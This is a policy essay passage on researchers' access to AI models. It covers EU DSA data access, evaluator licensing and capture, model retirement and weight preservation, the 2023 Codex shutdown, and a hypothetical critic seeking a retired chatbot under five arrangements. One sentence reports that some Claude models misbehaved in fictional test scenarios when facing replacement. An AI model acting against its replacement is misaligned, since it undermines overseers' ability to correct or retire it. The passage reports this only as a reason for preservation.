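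The DSA also requires applicants to have data management plans, a privacy risk assessment, and security controls that meet international standards. They must apply separately for each platform. A large university can probably meet these requirements, but a small one may not be able to. GESIS now advises applicants, and regulators are writing guidance.

The objection that data must be kept secret is harder to answer. Platforms told the Commission that their data was too sensitive to trust to researchers, although Weller noted that they regularly sell such data. AI developers have a better argument for secrecy when researchers want access to a model's weights.

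Legislators can partly limit a company's power to withhold findings by requiring that an oversight body see them too. Kalkar and colleagues would give the complete report to the company and the oversight body, and the relevant parts to anyone ruling on a dispute. The public would get a statement of what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limitations. Someone with legal authority could then see the evidence that the company wanted to hide. No one had that role when Anthropic redacted METR's November report. Outside critics still couldn't check the reasoning, because they would see only the public statement.

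Companies can also hinder an examination by supplying poor information. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan state auditors examined software used by the state's unemployment agency. The agency depended on the software's developer for the data and failed to give the auditors credible, complete records in time. A law that bound only the agency would not have covered the developer, which had the data. Platforms also produce the data that researchers receive under the DSA. Victor Alamercery, a Commission official who works on the DSA, has acknowledged that researchers will need to check this data against other sources, such as advertising registers and court documents.

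The strongest objection is that companies or politicians may capture whoever issues the licenses. This is a practical concern for the FRONTIER AI Act, under which the Commerce Department would license evaluators. In June 2026, the department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to selected partners without giving its criteria for choosing them. If it licensed evaluators the same way, it could exclude organizations that were inconvenient for the government or a favored company, and outsiders could not prove it.

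The regulator in Ireland, a small country, decides on researchers' access to most of the largest platforms. If that regulator is timid or overworked, it could hold up research across the whole EU. The Commission can fine a platform that refuses a request, but that won't help a researcher if the Irish regulator never sends the request.

A licensing body can also be captured without corruption. Kalkar and colleagues cite research on the close social ties between evaluators and developers' staff. If the body hires from this group, it may honestly judge that people with other concerns are unqualified.

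Remedies for capture used in other fields include published criteria, written reasons for refusals and appeals to a separate body. Ohio's proposed law would let the state revoke an evaluator's license if the evaluator lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. The DSA requires any experts the regulator consults to declare that they have no ties to the platform or the applicants. These measures would give outsiders more evidence than a developer's private choice does, though capture would still be possible.

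### What the laws give independent critics

Most of these laws are written for evaluators. The American laws and bills let approved organizations examine a developer, mainly for catastrophic risks. They give no right of access to a linguist who wants to study how a model represents grammar, or to a critic who thinks a company's safety tests are misleading. Either could seek a job with an approved evaluator, but the evaluator would be studying a different question.

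The DSA is the main exception, because it lets researchers choose their own question and requires the company to cooperate if a regulator agrees. But applicants for internal data must belong to a research organization, so an independent artist like Reid Southen, whose account Midjourney kept suspending, couldn't apply alone. The research must also concern systemic risks in the EU, which would probably exclude a purely scientific study of how a model works. Applicants don't have to live in the EU, though, so an American academic may get a legal route to some of OpenAI's internal data through a European regulator before getting one at home.

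## One request to study a retired model, decided five ways

A right to study a model is useless if the developer has deleted the model. Developers now replace models so quickly that a researcher may still be studying one when it becomes unavailable.

### Who keeps old models, and who can use them

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* lists outside research as one of several reasons. Another is that users get attached to particular models, and a third is that some Claude models misbehaved in fictional test scenarios when they faced replacement. Anthropic also thinks it possible, though speculative, that retirement matters morally to the models themselves.

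In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the promise went beyond anything he had seen from other labs. But it lapses if Anthropic goes out of business, and he wanted the company to arrange for someone else to look after the weights then, until they were safe to publish.

Anthropic's promise doesn't include letting anyone use the old models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says that requests to retired models fail, and acknowledges that researchers lose access for ongoing and comparative studies. The main exception is Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired in January 2026 but still offers to paying subscribers, and through the API to people who ask. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company intends to grant API access "liberally" but hasn't committed to doing the same for other models. Researchers who want to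 study those models have only the form for "special cases".

Anthropic says the cost of keeping models publicly available rises roughly in proportion to their number. That is a good reason not to run every old model for customers all year, but a weaker reason to refuse a single research project, because the company could load the model for a few weeks and then switch it off.

Researchers may have little time to study a model before its developer retires it. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and retired it 14 months later, with 61 days' notice. The company now promises at least 60 days' notice, but in the fall of 2024 it listed six months as the usual minimum. A research team could spend 60 days waiting for its university's ethics committee. Amazon and Google set their own schedules for some of the Claude models they host, so a model can remain available there for a while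 after Anthropic retires it.

OpenAI usually gives at least six months' notice before retiring its main models. Its retirement policy doesn't mention keeping the weights or giving researchers access afterwards. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown by arranging it with the sales team. OpenAI's research credits wouldn't help, because they work only on publicly available models. On January 14, 2027, OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 and the remaining versions of GPT-4o, along with every copy that customers have fine-tuned. The researchers who trained those models on insecure code will then lose the altered copies they studied, unless they can arrange continued access with OpenAI.

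Google describes retired models on its cloud service as "permanently deactivated", which leaves unclear whether it keeps their weights. Google planned to redirect requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to newer models from December 1, 2026, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). A researcher who reran an old test after that date could end up testing a newer model without noticing.

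xAI has given at least one old model away. In August 2025 it published the weights of Grok 2.5, which Elon Musk called the company's best model of the previous year, and said it would publish Grok 3 within six months, as reported by Jiang, in *Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China*.

### How researchers nearly lost Codex

Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote computer code, had been available as a free, limited test version since 2021. On Monday, March 20, 2023, OpenAI announced that it would shut Codex off that Thursday.

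Researchers objected that nobody would be able to reproduce their published work. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 computer science papers with "Codex" in their abstracts. The count is rough, since some of those papers may only have mentioned the model and other papers may have used it without naming it in the abstract. OpenAI told users to switch to GPT-3.5, but if an experiment gives a different result on a different model, researchers can't tell whether the original paper was wrong or the models simply differ.

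Twitter user jkronand (2023) had been writing a tutorial that combined recent methods for getting models to solve school mathematics problems. Nearly all the papers it drew on had used Codex, so the whole line of work became harder to check when the model was retired.

OpenAI spokesperson Logan Kilpatrick replied that Codex had been a free and limited test from the start, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023). Researchers had built a lot of work on a model OpenAI had never promised to keep. But within days Sam Altman wrote that the company hadn't realized how much people liked Codex and would continue to support it for researchers.

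Researchers had to apply through OpenAI's researcher program. As AI Snake Oil pointed out, the company decided who counted as a researcher and offered access only "for a limited period of time", without saying how long. Microsoft, which also hosted the main Codex model, planned to let customers already running it continue until June 14, 2024, according to its *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*. So it was evidently possible to keep the model running for another 15 months.

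Some people responded to the episode by telling academics to use open models. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* also argues that closed models are generally unsuited to science, with some exceptions, and that researchers should justify the model they choose. This is good advice for researchers who need a language model as a tool, but it doesn't help those studying a particular company's closed model.

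The Codex users also had advantages a critic wouldn't have. Many people lost the same model at once, and most wanted to continue their own work, not to find fault with OpenAI.

### A critic asks for a retired model

Suppose a computer scientist at a European university has published two papers criticizing a developer's safety claims. One of the developer's chatbots sometimes agreed with users who described delusions. The developer called this a minor flaw that affected one in 1,000 such conversations, and has since retired the model. The scientist suspects that the flaw was serious and that the developer knew.

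The academic could test the company's figure by ordinary prompting. If the figure was right, 5,000 test conversations should produce about five cases, and fewer than one in 4,000 such tests would produce fifteen or more. But the academic would need the chatbot as customers used it, with its filters and hidden instructions, because the weights alone might behave differently.

The academic also wants deep access, for two reasons. Business customers once fine-tuned this model for their own apps, and ordinary fine-tuning may have made the flaw much more common. The model's activations might show whether it failed to recognize a delusion or recognized it and agreed anyway, and these two failures would probably need different remedies.

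None of this would establish what the company knew, because a model's weights don't record what its developer's staff had read. For that, the academic needs the results of the tests the company ran before the release. Anthropic has promised to preserve a report on each model it retires, including its analysis of how the model was used, but it has not promised to show the report to outsiders.

The academic asks for the original chatbot, permission to fine-tune it and view its activations on the developer's servers, and the old test results. This example assumes the developer has kept everything. The rules below come from existing arrangements, except where a new law would be needed, but the outcomes are predictions.

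### Five answers

**The developer decides.** Staff can weigh the request however they like, and may say that it doesn't fit the company's priorities. If they follow Anthropic's practice, the academic can expect at best API access at the normal price. Anthropic doesn't offer fine-tuning through its own API, although it has allowed some through Amazon. The academic could still usefully run the 5,000 conversations, but the company might want to monitor them. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024), for safety researchers testing its forthcoming models, let OpenAI review their prompts and the replies. Such review helps to catch misuse, but here it would also show the company its critic's results before the study was finished.

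The developer can refuse without giving a reason, and the academic can't appeal. Outsiders couldn't learn much from a refusal. A company that knew the flaw was serious would be more likely to refuse than one with nothing to hide, which might agree to prove its point. But an honest company with no engineers to spare would also be more likely to refuse.

**A committee of the model's producers decides.** The academic would probably do a little better here, because a committee usually has some written criteria and may have to explain its decision. Its members would understand the request well, but some of them may have approved the statement that the flaw was minor, and they would now be deciding whether someone could check it. They could allow the prompting and reject the fine-tuning as unnecessary, which would seem moderate but leave out much of what the academic wanted to know. If the committee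 worked like the cancer genome consortium's, the academic would get detailed reasons and could appeal, but to the same office that had refused. Because the model is old, the team that built it may also have moved on, leaving nobody to answer the request.

**An outside body accredits the academic, and the developer keeps a veto.** Under rules like Britain's, wanting to challenge a published claim counts in the project's favor. The body finds that the academic is competent, the project is in the public interest and the developer's servers are suitable. But the developer says it can't spare the staff to set up the model. The academic can't do the study and has nothing to appeal against, because the accrediting body did its job properly.

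That assumes the body decides first. In Britain the holder normally does, so the request could end there without leaving any public record.

**A safe harbor applies.** Nobody has to approve the academic, but a promise not to sue or suspend people for testing the service doesn't help now that the developer has switched it off. The academic needed that protection while the model was still running, and even then it would have covered only the 5,000 conversations and whatever fine-tuning customers could buy, not the activations or the company's test results.

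The academic might still find a copy of the model at a cloud provider, but HackerOne's standard wording covers only systems that the company owns or controls, so it might not protect tests on the provider's servers. Without a copy, the academic has to rely on conversations that people saved before the shutdown. Researchers who suspect a flaw should therefore run their tests and save the results as soon as the developer announces a retirement date.

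**A regulator orders access.** No law described so far would give the academic all of this. The EU's Digital Services Act covers data, and the AI Act lets the European Commission send its own experts to examine a model. Suppose lawmakers extended the Digital Services Act's procedure to models on a developer's servers. The developer would probably argue that a model nobody can use poses no systemic risk. The academic could reply that newer models may have inherited the flaw and that the developer may still be describing serious flaws as minor. A regulator could reasonably accept either argument, so the law would have to mention retired models explicitly.

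It would also have to make developers keep the weights of retired models. Under the existing procedure, a platform can object that it doesn't have what the researcher wants, and a developer that had deleted the weights could truthfully make the same objection. If the regulator approved the request, the academic might wait eight months or more for access. The old model wouldn't change in the meantime, but people might be using a newer one with the same flaw.

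The academic may have a better chance of getting the test results than of getting the model itself. From January 2027 researchers can ask for OpenAI's tests of new ChatGPT features, though it isn't clear whether that right would cover safety tests of a retired model.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Criteria | Reasons for a refusal | Appeal | Who controls publication | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
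| Developer's discretion | Company staff | The company's priorities | None promised | None | The academic for prompting; for deep access, a contract that may allow redaction | Refusal, or prompting only |
| Producers' committee | People who built the model | Written by the committee | Depends on the committee | Often to the same people | The academic, perhaps after an embargo | Prompting, with fine-tuning refused or delayed |
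| Accreditation with a veto | An outside body, then the developer | Competence, public interest and security; none for the veto | From the body, but not from the developer | Only against the body's procedures | The academic, after a check for confidential details | Approval but no model |
| Safe harbor | Nobody beforehand | Good faith and rules on reporting | Not applicable | Not applicable, as there is no access to restore | The academic, after giving the company time to fix the flaw | Nothing left to test |
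| Regulator's order, under an extended law | The regulator | Qualifications, independence, necessity and systemic risk | Yes | Probably to a national court | The academic, who must publish | Access to the model, and perhaps the test results, after months |

Only the last arrangement is likely to give this academic the model, and it requires a law that doesn't exist. An independent board with a binding contract could do the same, but only if the developer signed it before knowing who would apply.

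### Which risks fall with a model's age

A leak of an old model would usually do less harm than a leak of a new one, because a criminal gains little by stealing a model once anyone can download an equally capable one. The retirement date doesn't show whether such a model is available, so the developer could compare the retired model, without its safeguards, against the best open-weight models on tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. According to AE Studio (2026), a company that does research with Anthropic, Dario Amodei has taken a similar position on open-weight models, writing that whether they add risk "should emerge from testing".

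The company also has less to lose commercially, because competitors have little reason to copy a product it has stopped selling. But if it still uses the same architecture or training method, someone who studies the old model closely may learn trade secrets that apply to the current one.

Other risks hardly change. Instructions for making a pathogen don't expire, and neither does private information the model may have memorized from its training data. The developer still couldn't recall leaked weights. A way around an old model's safeguards may also work on its successors, so a researcher who finds one should warn the developer before publishing.

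AE Studio and Anthropic have tested training a model so that dangerous knowledge, such as advanced virology, sits in separate modules that the developer can remove before publishing the weights. With those modules removed, the model behaved as if it had never learned the material, even after simulated attackers tried to train it back in. A developer that trained its models this way could eventually publish more of them. The academic could probably study delusions in the published version, but someone checking an old claim about biological weapons would need the full one.

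The developer's fear of embarrassment may not fade either. If the developer knew the flaw was serious and told customers otherwise, they could still sue, and investors would still want to know. That gives it a reason to refuse the academic even when the model has become fairly harmless. It could also delete the weights, unless it had promised or was legally required to keep them.
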